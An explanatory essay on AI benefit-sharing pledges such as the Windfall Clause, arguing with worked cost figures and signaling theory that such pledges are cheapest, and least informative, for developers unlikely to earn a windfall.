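# Why AI benefit-sharing pledges are cheapest for developers unlikely to win

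## What is a benefit-sharing pledge, and why might the wrong developers sign it?

A benefit-sharing pledge is an AI developer's advance promise to give away part of the wealth it gains from advanced AI. Supporters worry that one company, or a handful, could end up with a very large share of the world economy, and they want to settle how to distribute that wealth before anyone has it. The main objection is that companies acting in their own financial interest will sign most readily when they don't expect to earn a fortune from AI, because they give up almost nothing by promising to share money they will probably never have. Signing is a much larger sacrifice for a company with a good chance of earning that fortune. The public may therefore learn little about anyone's good intentions from the list of signatories, and the company that does get rich may not be on it.

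In *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported that leading developers were drawing up ways to share their wealth while preparing to sell stock to the public, but had not yet settled how the plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries. Most of the theory on benefit sharing comes from an older and stricter proposal.

### The Windfall Clause

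The Windfall Clause is a benefit-sharing pledge that O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues set out in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford University. A firm that adopts the clause agrees to donate a meaningful part of its profits if AI ever brings it a windfall, defined as annual profits equal to a sizeable fraction of the world's total output, usually 1%. *The Windfall Clause* found no firm in history that had reached that threshold. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, made profits equal to about 0.06% of world output that year. In a later restatement of the idea, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, put the world's most profitable company several hundred billion dollars short of that threshold.

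The whole objection depends on the clause being voluntary. Unlike a tax, which a government can impose on every developer, the clause applies only to firms that see some advantage in signing it.

The pledge is also meant to be binding. The firm would sign a contract with a "distributor", a body that receives the money and spends it for the public good. The distributor could sue if the firm refused to pay. O'Keefe and his co-authors thought the contract would hold partly because American courts have traditionally been willing to enforce promises to charities. But *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a later legal critique, argues that under English law, breaking the contract would probably be cheaper for a developer than honouring it.

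The definition also includes timing. In a short conference version of *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) wanted the commitment in force before any individual firm had a serious prospect of such profits. A firm owes nothing until its profits come near the threshold. Small payments begin when profits are somewhat below 1% of world output, so that the firm gets used to paying. Above 1%, the share rises in brackets, much as an income tax does.

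The phrase comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that machines far more capable than people should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. He suggested that a firm could honour that principle by keeping its profits up to some very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and distributing anything above it to everyone. He thought this would cost a firm practically nothing because any given firm was so unlikely to reach the ceiling, and the objection to pledges starts from the same observation.

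In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe recalled that people at Bostrom's institute liked the idea but left it alone for some years because of a legal doubt. Company directors owe a duty to their shareholders, and giving away an enormous sum looks like a breach of it. Bostrom's institute asked O'Keefe to research the question when he was an intern there in summer 2018. He concluded that the clause was lawful in the United States, because courts judge a corporate gift by what directors could reasonably expect when they agreed to it. A windfall is improbable and probably far off, so the cost looks small at signing, and directors can weigh it against benefits such as public goodwill. O'Keefe compared the clause to stock options, which cost a young company little when it grants them but occasionally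 turn out to be worth billions.

This defence is awkward because it depends on the signatory being unlikely to win. O'Keefe acknowledged in the interview that a firm very close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) would face such a large expected cost that its directors probably could not justify signing.

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause to guard against several dangers. AI might destroy jobs faster than people could retrain, or send most of the gains to the shareholders of a few firms, and the resulting anger might disrupt the transition to a richer economy. They also hoped that a binding promise would strengthen the general expectation that developers work for the common good. They said they did not object to taxing the windfall. But a tax mainly helps the citizens of the country that collects it, whereas a private contract can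 send money anywhere, and its advocates need to persuade only a few companies. The international part of the idea has lasted. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) still cites the 2020 report for a "Windfall Trust" that would hold part of the returns from AI for all living people.

### Four promises that people often confuse

Companies and journalists use similar language for promises that differ in who pays and when. The objection applies more to some of these promises than to others.

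The Windfall Clause is a promise to share future profits. Signing it costs nothing, and if the company never earns a windfall, nobody pays more than a token amount. If it does earn one, it pays out of profits that would otherwise have belonged to its shareholders at that time. Earlier shareholders may bear some of the cost too, if buyers anticipate the obligation and pay less for the stock. Managers need not lose much. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an online critique, goes further and argues that the clause would chiefly benefit management, leaving it with more effective wealth and power than ordinary corporate governance would allow.

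In a **grant of company stock**, the company issues or sets aside shares for a charity or a fund, and each existing shareholder then owns a slightly smaller fraction of the business. Shareholders bear that cost from the time of the grant, and the gift grows in dollar value if the company does well. A company with no hope of a windfall still gives something up, since 5% of its stock is worth 5% of the company's current value. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) is a recent example. It commits 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholders' approval, but Anthropic will wholly own the fund that holds them, and outsiders gain only when the fund pays out. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggested a hybrid, in which a firm could promise to create shares for a nonprofit only if its profits or market value passed a certain level. Shareholders would then bear the cost only once the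 firm passed that level, much as they do when a firm pledges a share of its profits.

**A cap on investors' returns.** Investors agree when they invest that they will receive no more than a certain multiple of their money, and anything beyond that goes to a charitable purpose. OpenAI adopted a cap in 2019 that limited its first backers to one hundred times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The capped investors bear the cost, and only once their returns hit the limit. That can happen well short of a windfall, because the cap depends on the price an investor paid, not on the size of the world economy. An investor who bought into a company worth $1 billion would reach a hundredfold return when it was worth around $100 billion, ignoring later share issues, and many ordinary companies have grown larger than that.

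Founders who promise to donate their fortunes pay out of their own holdings, usually when they sell shares or give them away. The company owes nothing, and the other shareholders keep everything they had. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). A founder can become very rich from a public offering long before the company earns 1% of world output, or even if it never does, so this kind of promise may cost a lot even if a rival wins. Its weakness is that it doesn't cover any part of a windfall that belongs to other people.

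Totals can hide these differences. Anthropic estimates that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", according to the same Associated Press story, but that figure combines the new fund with earlier commitments.

The objection that these pledges attract the wrong developers is strongest against a share of profits owed only after a windfall, because a company that expects to lose also expects to pay almost nothing. It is weaker against an unconditional grant of stock. A likely winner still gives up more dollars than a likely loser, but both give up the same fraction of their value.

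### The argument in steps

A developer's odds of winning, written *p*, are the probability that it earns the windfall. A likely leader has a high *p*, and a laggard has a low *p*.

1. The expected cost of a pledge rises with the odds of winning. Expected cost means what the pledge would cost if it came due, discounted to today's money and multiplied by *p*.
2. The benefits of signing, such as goodwill and easier hiring, rise more slowly as *p* goes up, or do not rise at all.
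3. Laggards therefore sign more readily than likely leaders.
4. A signature is therefore poor evidence of good intent, and the eventual winner has probably not bound itself.

Suppose a developer pledges to give away a fraction τ of its windfall. Let *C* be the discounted cost if the pledge comes due, which rises with τ, and let *B*(*p*) be the benefit of signing to a developer whose chance of winning is *p*. A developer that cares only about money signs when *B*(*p*) is greater than *p* × *C*. Step 2 is the claim that each extra percentage point of *p* adds less to *B*(*p*) than to *p* × *C*. If so, the net gain from signing shrinks as a developer's prospects improve, and at some point it may become a loss.

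For the same promise and the same prize, doubling a developer's chance of winning doubles the expected cost of the pledge. For a developer with almost no chance of winning, that cost is close to zero. O'Keefe made this point in the Future of Life Institute interview, where he offered to commit on the spot to giving away 75% of any trillion dollars he received.

The proposal's advocates made much of this argument first. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that a firm's willingness to sign should be "negatively correlated" with its chance of earning a windfall in the near future, provided that its managers respect their duties to shareholders. They meant to reassure some early readers, who had feared that signing would look like a boast about the firm's prospects. As a partial remedy, they suggested that firms with better odds could promise less, which would make the expected cost more even across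 firms. Yet the same report calls a signature a "convincing, costly signal" of a firm's ethical intentions, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim when the firm has almost no chance of paying.

Step 2 is the contested one because it is an empirical claim about how companies, their staff and governments behave. Goodwill might well be worth more to a likely leader than to a laggard. A famous developer has more customers to please and more hostile politicians to calm, and it may have more to lose if the public turns against it. If the benefits of goodwill grow with a developer's chance of winning as fast as the expected cost of the pledge does, likely leaders have as much reason to sign as anyone, and steps 3 and 4 no longer follow.

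Step 3 also assumes that developers have some idea of where they stand. Firms have little reason to sort themselves into signers and refusers before they know who is ahead, but they have a strong reason once the ranking is clear. This is why O'Keefe said in the interview that "the clock is ticking". If a windfall is getting closer, each year of delay makes the pledge more expensive for the firms most likely to win.

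Benefit-sharing pledges are prone to what economists call adverse selection, in which an offer tends to attract mainly the parties for whom it matters least or who are the worst to have in it. In health insurance, for example, people who expect to fall ill are the keenest to buy, while the insurer would rather cover the healthy. The developers keenest to sign a pledge are those that will probably never have to pay.

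Step 4 contains two conclusions, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that outsiders learn little about a developer's character from a promise that required little sacrifice. The second is that a pledge distributes nothing if every developer but the winner has signed it, which would matter even if nobody treated signatures as a sign of virtue. O'Keefe and his co-authors listed a similar objection to their plan, that no firm with a realistic chance of a windfall would sign. They gave reasons for hope but called the matter an empirical prediction. In the interview, O'Keefe said that if the objection turned out to be true, there might be little anyone could do to change it.

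The simple argument leaves out safety-branded developers, whose public identity rests on caution and public benefit. They have a second reason to sign, because the promise suits their image and refusing could embarrass them in front of the staff and customers whom that image attracted. They may therefore sign whether they are ahead or behind. If a safety-branded laggard signs, the reason is hard to identify, since low cost and image both predict a signature. If a safety-branded leader signs, that does not show that leaders in general would. Whether a likely leader without such a reputation signs would be more informative.

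## How much more does a pledge cost a likely leader than a laggard?

If two developers make the same promise about the same windfall, the promise costs a likely leader with a 30% chance of winning 300 times as much as it costs a laggard with a 0.1% chance. The dollar amounts depend on how much a winner would owe, when the payments would start and how heavily a firm discounts the future. "The Windfall Clause" works through one example, and its figures are still a useful base, although its discounting needs correcting.

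### What a signatory would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched a schedule of payments as a "proof of concept", not a firm proposal. Each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket. Profits are the pre-tax income of the whole company, including subsidiaries, so earnings from phones or oil count as much as earnings from AI. The dollar amounts below assume world output of $126.3 trillion in 2026, the April projection at market exchange rates in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

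| Annual profits as a share of world output | The same bracket in 2026 dollars | Share owed of profits inside the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

A company with profits of exactly 1% of world output would owe about $11 billion, which is less than 1% of its profits. It would owe 20 cents of every extra dollar above that level. At 2% of world output it would owe about a tenth of its total profits, and at 10% about 18%. Almost all the cost therefore comes from profits above the 1% line. By design, the total owed never jumps, because a jump would give a firm a reason to hold its profits just below the line.

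The example is set in 2060, a date taken from AI researchers' forecasts of when AI would outperform people at every economically relevant task. A signatory makes a $5 trillion profit that year, in 2010 dollars, while the world economy produces $268 trillion. The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion of profit. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

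That total would be smaller if the world economy were larger, because the pledge depends on the firm's profit as a share of world output. The $268 trillion is an OECD projection, and the paper notes that it may not allow for the arrival of advanced AI. If AI raised world output to $500 trillion instead, the same $5 trillion profit would be exactly at the 1% threshold, and the firm would owe only $45 billion.

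### From the annual payment to the expected cost

A payment due in 2060 weighs little on a firm that signs today. To find out how little, let *A* be the annual payment, *T* the number of years until it starts, and *d* the value today of a dollar due in one year. If the payments then continue forever, their present cost is

*C* = *A* × *d*^*T* / (1 − *d*)

and the expected cost is *p* × *C*, where *p* is the developer's odds of winning. O'Keefe and colleagues put the present cost at $64.934 billion for a firm signing in 2019. They then gave the firm a 1% chance of winning, which they called optimistic, and arrived at an expected cost of $649.34 million.

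Their conference paper gives the discount rate as 10% a year, which normally means dividing by 1.1 for each year of waiting. The formula in the full report instead multiplies by 0.9, equivalent to a rate of about 11.1%, and the difference is large over 41 years. A conventional 10% rate gives a present cost of about $108 billion if the payments start in 2060, or $98 billion if they start a year later. The calculations below use the published figure of $64.9 billion, but the usual method would make it about two-thirds higher.

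| Odds of winning | Expected cost, authors' discounting | Expected cost, conventional 10% from 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $65 million | $108 million |
| 1% | $649 million | $1.1 billion |
| 10% | $6.5 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 30% | $19.5 billion | $32.4 billion |

"The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good" uses the 1% case to argue that the clause resembles ordinary corporate giving. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $446.7 million, or about $414 million in 2010 dollars. The paper puts the expected cost of signing at $649 million, about 60% more than Gilead's gift. With conventional discounting, the cost would be 2.6 times the gift. But the comparison also makes the clause look too expensive, because Gilead gave its money in a single year, whereas the $649 million covers every payment the signatory would ever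 expect to make. If the firm spread that cost evenly over all future years, it would pay roughly $70 million a year.

The pledge is cheap for a firm with a 1% chance of winning. For a firm with a 30% chance, the expected cost is 47 times Gilead's gift, or more than $2 billion a year even when spread over all future years. A board could reasonably approve the pledge in the first case and balk in the second, even if its members cared about the public equally in both.

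O'Keefe and his co-authors assumed perpetual payments "for extreme simplicity". Discounting limits the effect of this assumption by reducing the present value of later payments. The first ten payments make up about 65% of the total present cost, so a windfall that lasted only a decade would have a present cost of about $42 billion.

The starting date matters far more. The same forecast made in 2026 would put the first payment 34 years away instead of 41, doubling the present cost to about $136 billion. With the first payment ten years away, the present cost would be $1.7 trillion. The laggard with a 0.1% chance of winning would face an expected cost of $1.7 billion, and the likely leader with a 30% chance would face about $510 billion. The ratio is still 300 to 1, but it is hard to imagine a company taking on an expected cost that large in exchange for goodwill. Pledging early keeps the leader's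 cost within the range that companies sometimes spend voluntarily, which may not be true if it pledges late.

### When a firm signs

By the paper's figures, each percentage point of *p* adds $649 million to *p* × *C*, the cost that the benefits of signing must exceed. The argument depends on how much the same percentage point adds to those benefits.

Suppose signing is worth $500 million to every developer, regardless of its chance of winning. Since the pledge would cost a winner $64.9 billion, the break-even chance of winning is about 0.8%. Developers with a smaller chance sign and those with a larger chance refuse, as the critic predicts. Changing the discount rate moves this threshold (conventional discounting lowers it to about 0.5%), but laggards still sign.

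The prediction can hold even if benefits rise steeply with a developer's lead. Suppose signing brings $500 million plus another $400 million for each percentage point of *p*. A laggard at 0.1% then gains $540 million, and a likely leader at 30% gains $12.5 billion, about 23 times as much. The leader still refuses because its expected cost is $19.5 billion. The break-even probability rises only to 2%.

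If each percentage point brings $700 million instead, the leader gains $21.5 billion from signing, which is $2 billion more than the pledge costs it. The laggard comes out about $500 million ahead. Every developer signs, and the likely leader has the strongest reason to do so.

In both cases, a 300-fold increase in *p* brings much less than a 300-fold increase in the benefits. The critic's argument requires benefits to grow proportionally more slowly than *p*, because if a laggard signs and a leader refuses, the laggard must be getting more benefit per percentage point of *p*. But the $700 million case shows that this isn't sufficient. The benefits must also be less than the cost, in dollars, somewhere within the range of odds that real developers have.

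Nobody has measured what leading developers gain in recruiting and politics well enough to say which case is closest to the truth. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the timing favours signing, because a firm gains goodwill as soon as it signs and pays decades later. At their discount rate, a dollar due in 2060 cost a firm in 2019 about 1.3 cents, so even a modest immediate benefit could outweigh a very large eventual payment. A dollar due in ten years costs 35 cents, which removes most of that advantage.

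### What the brackets would take from current profits

In 2018, Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was the only firm with profits above 0.1% of world output, or about $87 billion based on the IMF figure for that year. The AI boom has since pushed at least one technology company past that threshold. Nvidia, which sells the chips that many AI developers depend on, had net income of $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Four quarters like that would bring in $261 billion, or about 0.2% of world output. Under the pledge, Nvidia would owe 1% of the $135 billion above 0.1% of world output, or roughly $1.4 billion a year.

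That is an underestimate, because the schedule applies to profits before tax and net income is calculated after tax. Operating income is closer, since it is calculated before tax and also excludes items such as interest and investment gains. Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter. At that pace, it would make $310 billion a year and owe about $1.8 billion. Future quarters may be worse, but operating income over the latest two quarters alone was $141 billion, which already exceeds the annual threshold.

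The payment also depends on the measure of world output. Adjusting for the fact that a dollar buys more in poorer countries raises the IMF projection for 2026 to $222.8 trillion. The 0.1% line then rises to $223 billion, and Nvidia's payment falls to about $900 million. A real contract would have to specify the measure, since the choice can halve a signatory's bill.

Either payment is small compared with Nvidia's profits. Even $1.8 billion is about 0.6% of a year's operating income. By the paper's estimate, a typical large American company already gives somewhat more than that to charity, about 1% of its profits. Nvidia's annual profits would have to quadruple to reach the 20% bracket.

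Yet these small payments would cost Nvidia more than they may seem to, because they would begin immediately and not depend on winning anything. If Nvidia owed $1.8 billion every year from now on, the present cost would be about $18 billion at the paper's discount rate. That is of the same order as the $19.5 billion cost to a likely leader with a 30% chance of a windfall in the 2060 example, even allowing for that example's use of 2010 dollars. Nvidia would therefore have a serious reason to hesitate before signing, whatever its odds of a windfall.

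Payments in the 1% bracket depend on what a company earns now, so a likely leader in AI doesn't always owe more than a laggard. A very profitable company with mediocre AI models could owe money every year, while a start-up with the best models in the world would owe nothing until it made a great deal of money.

### How the design changes the gap

The 300-to-1 ratio comes from the two developers' chances of crossing the line at which serious payments begin. Moving that line changes the ratio.

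In an invented example, a likely leader has an 80% chance of eventually earning at least 0.1% of world output and a 30% chance of earning at least 1%. A laggard's chances are about 10% and 0.1%. If a pledge required a fixed payment from any firm that reached the lower threshold, its expected cost would be about eight times as high for the leader as for the laggard. If the same payment were due only at the upper threshold, the expected cost would be 300 times as high. The higher threshold widens the gap because many firms might become very profitable, but a laggard has almost no chance of a true windfall.

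The threshold is high for good reasons. It keeps the expected cost low enough for directors to defend to shareholders, and it lets a signatory compete without a heavy obligation until it is already enormously successful. Unfortunately, it also means that signing costs a laggard almost nothing.

Small early payments reduce the problem a little. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted them because a firm that had already paid small sums would find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound, and because the body distributing the money could settle its procedures while the stakes were low. They accepted that such payments might make it harder to find signatories.

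Their cost example leaves out these payments because it assumes that a firm without a windfall owes nothing. If a developer that crosses the lower line but misses the windfall earns 0.5% of world output in 2060, it would make $1.34 trillion and owe $10.7 billion a year, with a present cost of about $1.4 billion. Under the same invented odds, the laggard has a 10% chance of this outcome, which adds $143 million to its expected cost of $65 million. The leader has a 50% chance, which adds about $700 million to its $19.5 billion.

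The leader's cost is now just under 100 times the laggard's. The dollar gap has grown slightly, but the laggard's expected cost has more than tripled.

An immediate grant of stock would cost a laggard much more than a windfall-only pledge. Suppose a laggard worth $20 billion and a likely leader worth $900 billion each give away 5% of their shares. The leader gives up $45 billion, 45 times the laggard's $1 billion, but that $1 billion is about 15 times what the laggard would expect to pay under the windfall-only pledge. Google offers a partial precedent. When it filed to go public in 2004, it announced that it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation, and it followed through the next year.

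The grant has to be unconditional to have this effect. Agreeing to the proposed hybrid, in which a nonprofit gets shares only after a windfall, would cost a laggard as little as signing the original clause.

Another of their variations bases the payments on a firm's market value instead of its profits. They thought this especially promising because a company can't easily push down its own share price without upsetting its shareholders. Investors often bid up a company long before its profits arrive, so a likely leader might have to start paying years earlier. It might even owe money in a year when it made no profit, which would be awkward for a developer still spending heavily to stay ahead.

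The most direct remedy proposed is for firms with better odds to promise less, but equalizing expected costs this way would leave little to share if a leader won. To give a developer with a 30% chance of winning the same expected cost as one with a 0.1% chance, the contract would have to cut the leader's payments to one three-hundredth of the laggard's. In the 2060 example, a winning leader would owe about $1.6 billion a year out of profits of $5 trillion.

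## What does a signature tell outsiders about the developer?

A developer may sign a benefit-sharing pledge because it doesn't expect to win, or because it wants the public to share in the gains. An outsider who sees only the signature can't tell which. If nobody could make the developer pay, the outsider learns even less, because a developer with neither reason could sign and then refuse to pay.

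### A promise that nobody can enforce

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it requires no sacrifice and doesn't bind the speaker. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) adds that the listener can't verify the statement, but argues that it can still be informative, depending on what the speaker would gain by lying.

Their example is a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer that doesn't. The employer has a demanding job for an able person and an easier one for someone less able. If Sally would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can just ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and performance is hard to monitor, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer will learn nothing from her answer.

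*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses cases where the speaker's interests partly match the listener's. In Farrell and Rabin's version, Sally wants the employer to think her somewhat abler than she is, but not so able that it gives her work she can't handle. Precise claims wouldn't be credible, because the employer would discount them and Sally would inflate them further to compensate. But she can truthfully say which of a few broad ranges her ability falls in and be believed, because claiming the next range up would exaggerate her ability more than she wants. The more closely the two sides' interests match, the more information this kind of talk can convey.

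Outsiders can learn little from an unenforceable pledge, because almost any developer would like the public to think it generous, whatever it plans to do with a windfall. A developer might still avoid sounding too generous, since governments and charities could start planning around the money, so even a vague promise to share may carry a little information. Specifying an exact percentage adds no information if nobody can enforce it.

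Farrell and Rabin also offer two tests for statements of intent. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to follow through. When someone tells a friend which restaurant she is going to, her statement passes both tests, because she wants company and will go wherever she expects the friend to go.

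An unenforceable pledge isn't self-signalling, because a developer that plans to keep everything also wants the public to believe it will share. The pledge probably isn't self-committing either. Once the windfall arrives, the public's trust doesn't by itself make sharing more profitable than keeping the money, although staff and customers who relied on the promise might punish a developer for breaking it.

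A promise that fails these tests can still have value. Farrell and Rabin noted that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, and an executive who promises to share may well mean it. But an executive who doesn't mean it can make the same promise without giving anything up.

### A promise with a real cost

If a distributor can enforce the pledge, a developer that signs may have to pay. Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* when a costly act like this reveals a hidden trait.

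In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart when hiring. A level of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a required level *k* and 1 to everyone else, so reaching *k* raises a worker's pay by 1. If *k* is above 1, the less productive workers don't get the required education, because it would cost them more than the raise. The more productive workers get it as long as *k*/2 is below 1, which means *k* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education in this example doesn't make anyone more productive.

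The sorting works only because education costs the productive workers less. If it cost everyone the same, all the workers would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Spence added that one type of ability may lower the cost of education while another raises it, so an employer could learn from education when filling some jobs but not others. Pledges have the same complication, because outsiders want to know about two hidden traits and only one of them lowers the cost of pledging.

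### Weakness or goodwill?

One trait is capability, or the developer's odds of winning, *p*. The other is goodwill, meaning how much the developer values the donation for its own sake. Let *g* be the value it places on each dollar it gives away, from 0 for a developer that cares only about its own money to 1 for a developer that is just as happy to see the public have it. If *C* is again the discounted cost of a pledge that comes due, the developer's expected loss from signing is

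*p* × *C* × (1 − *g*)

and it signs when the benefit *B* is greater than that.

A strong developer can't prove its capability by signing a pledge, because signing is cheapest for the weakest developers. A pledge can signal goodwill, though, because developers that put more value on the money they give away lose less by signing. Of two developers with the same odds of winning, one that values a donated dollar at 50 cents loses half as much by signing as one that values it at nothing.

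An outsider who sees a signature learns only that *p* × (1 − *g*) is smaller than *B*/*C*. The developer could have poor odds of winning or a lot of goodwill. The table shows how much goodwill a developer needs before it will sign, if signing is worth $500 million to each developer and the pledge would cost a winner $64.9 billion, as in the earlier example.

| Odds of winning | Value the developer must place on a donated dollar before it signs |
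|---|---|
| 0.1% | None |
| 1% | 23 cents |
| 5% | 85 cents |
| 30% | 97 cents |

Outsiders learn nothing about a developer's goodwill from its signature if it has a 0.1% chance of winning. If they know its chance is 30%, they can infer from the same signature that it values money for the public almost as much as money for itself.

This conclusion depends heavily on the benefit staying at $500 million. In the earlier case where signing also brings $700 million for each percentage point of *p*, even a selfish leader signs, so outsiders can't infer goodwill from its signature. To judge a signatory's motives, they need to know its odds of winning and what it gets in return for signing.

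A developer unlikely to win would struggle to prove its goodwill by promising more. Spence pointed out that sorting also requires enough options in the right range of costs. If his workers could buy only one unit of education or three, one unit would be too little to set the productive workers apart and three would cost them more than the raise was worth. Similarly, a standard pledge gives a developer with a 0.1% chance of winning no option expensive enough to be revealing. Even if it promised the entire $5 trillion annual profit in the 2060 example, its expected cost would be about $665 million. It would show only about as much goodwill as a developer with a 1% chance that promised a tenth of the profit, because their expected costs would be roughly the same.

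*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models a similar problem. People do good deeds partly because they care about the cause, partly for material rewards and partly to look good. Observers in the model must infer two hidden traits, altruism and greed, from one deed, much as outsiders must infer a developer's goodwill and its odds of winning from one signature. A reward makes the inference harder, because a person who accepts payment for a good deed might have wanted only the payment. Rewards can even reduce how much good people do. The paper cites an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in which schoolchildren collecting for charity brought in less money when they received performance incentives.

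Publicity has a similar drawback. Bénabou and Tirole found that it generally encourages good deeds but also makes observers suspect that people do them for appearances. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested publicizing and celebrating firms' commitments to win their support for the Windfall Clause. If this publicity doubled the benefit of signing from $500 million to $1 billion, a developer with a 1% chance of winning would sign without any goodwill, and one with a 5% chance would need to value a donated dollar at 69 cents instead of 85. More developers would sign, but outsiders could infer less about their motives from their signatures.

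### An example with ten developers

Suppose ten developers are competing and exactly one will earn the windfall. Two leaders each have a 30% chance of earning it, and eight laggards each have a 5% chance. Each leader has a 10% chance of signing the pledge, and each laggard has a 50% chance. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how misleading a list of signatories can be.

| | Leaders | Laggards | All developers |
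|---|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Combined chance of winning | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Share that sign | 10% | 50% | 42% |
| Expected number of signatories | 0.2 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Chance that the winner comes from this group and has signed | 6% | 20% | 26% |

On average, 42% of the developers sign, but the winner has signed only 26% of the time. If signing had nothing to do with a developer's prospects, both figures would be 42%. Across many such industries, only about 5% of signatories would be leaders (an average of 0.2 out of 4.2), although leaders make up 20% of all developers. In about four out of five of these industries, neither leader would sign.

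Recruiting more laggards raises the share of developers who sign more than it raises the chance that the winner has signed. If all eight laggards signed and the leaders' behaviour didn't change, an average of 82% of developers would have signed, but the winner would still be missing more than half the time. If both leaders signed and the laggards' signing rate stayed at 50%, the chance of having the winner's signature would rise to 80%.

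The same example can show how well a signature indicates goodwill. Suppose 10% of the developers in each group are public-spirited and sign whatever their odds of winning, while the rest sign only if it is in their interest. Signing is never in a leader's interest, so only the public-spirited leaders sign. Among the laggards, 10% sign out of public spirit and another 40% out of self-interest.

An outsider who can't tell leaders from laggards should then put the chance that a signatory is public-spirited at about 24%, well above the 10% for developers in general, so the signature is some evidence of public spirit. The chance is 20% for a known laggard and 100% for a known leader, because in this example no selfish leader signs. Some selfish leaders would probably sign in practice, but even if one in twenty did, the chance for a known leader would still be 69%.

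Spence reserved "signal" for things that people can choose to change, such as their education, and used "index" for visible traits that they can't change, such as age. In his model, employers can judge education separately among people who share an index, such as those of the same age. A developer's position in the race isn't fixed as age is, but outsiders who can see it can use it similarly, by comparing a signatory with other developers whose odds of winning are about the same. They will make mistakes, because a developer knows more than they do about its unreleased models.

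### Can the pledge be both costly and cheap?

O'Keefe and colleagues called a signature a "convincing, costly signal" of ethical intent. They were responding to critics who had dismissed many of AI companies' published ethical principles as "ethics washing". A binding promise of money was supposed to be harder to dismiss. But their report also describes the clause as low-cost in expectation and, in its legal argument, says the present expected cost is probably "very low for any signatory".

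A pledge can have a modest cost by the standards of a very large company and still separate selfish developers from those that value giving, but only if their odds of winning fall within a fairly narrow range. If signing brings a $500 million benefit, a selfish developer with a 1% chance of winning refuses. A developer with the same odds that values a donated dollar at 50 cents signs, because it expects to lose only about $325 million from the pledge.

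A developer with enough goodwill to value a donated dollar at 50 cents would sign, and convince outsiders by signing, only if its odds of winning were between about 0.8% and 1.5%. Below that range, selfish developers sign too, so the signature isn't convincing. Above it, even this developer refuses. A likely leader with a 30% chance of winning would send a very convincing signal by signing, but the pledge's expected cost would not be very low.

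O'Keefe and his co-authors expected that the clause could leave signatories better off overall. But if signing is profitable even for a purely selfish developer, a signature can't show that the developer isn't selfish. Spence saw the same limit in education as a signal to employers. If education raises productivity too much relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily in it, and employers may no longer learn anything about applicants from it.

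Corporate law also makes it harder to judge a developer's goodwill from its signature. A manager who strictly follows the duty to shareholders signs only if the company benefits, however much the manager personally wants to share. Outsiders can then infer a good deal about the developer's prospects from the signature, but very little about its goodwill. In practice, American courts give managers wide discretion, so goodwill can probably have some influence on the decision.

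In the report, O'Keefe and colleagues answer a similar objection, that the clause can't be very valuable to the public if it costs firms so little. They reply that people may worry less about AI just because they know the pledge exists, even if it never comes due. They also argue that shareholders heavily discount a payment decades away, whereas society shouldn't discount harms such as a lasting concentration of power in the same way. This is a reasonable defence of the pledge's value, but it doesn't make a cheap signature better evidence of the signatory's character.

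### Hiding strength or advertising it

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modelled a race between AI developers. They analysed an early pledge, which firms make before a clear leader emerges, and a late pledge, which they make once everyone knows everyone's capabilities. They left pledges by firms that each know only their own strength to further research, explaining in a footnote that such a pledge is harder to study because it would also signal the firm's hidden capabilities.

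Yet real developers are often in that situation, which gives them another reason to consider how others will interpret their choice. In the ten-developer example, outsiders who see a developer refuse to sign should raise their estimate of the chance that it is a leader from 20% to 31%. A developer that has secretly pulled ahead might therefore sign to avoid alerting its rivals. It would have to value secrecy very highly to accept a leader's expected cost, but if leaders often signed for this reason, outsiders could no longer take a signature as a sign of weakness.

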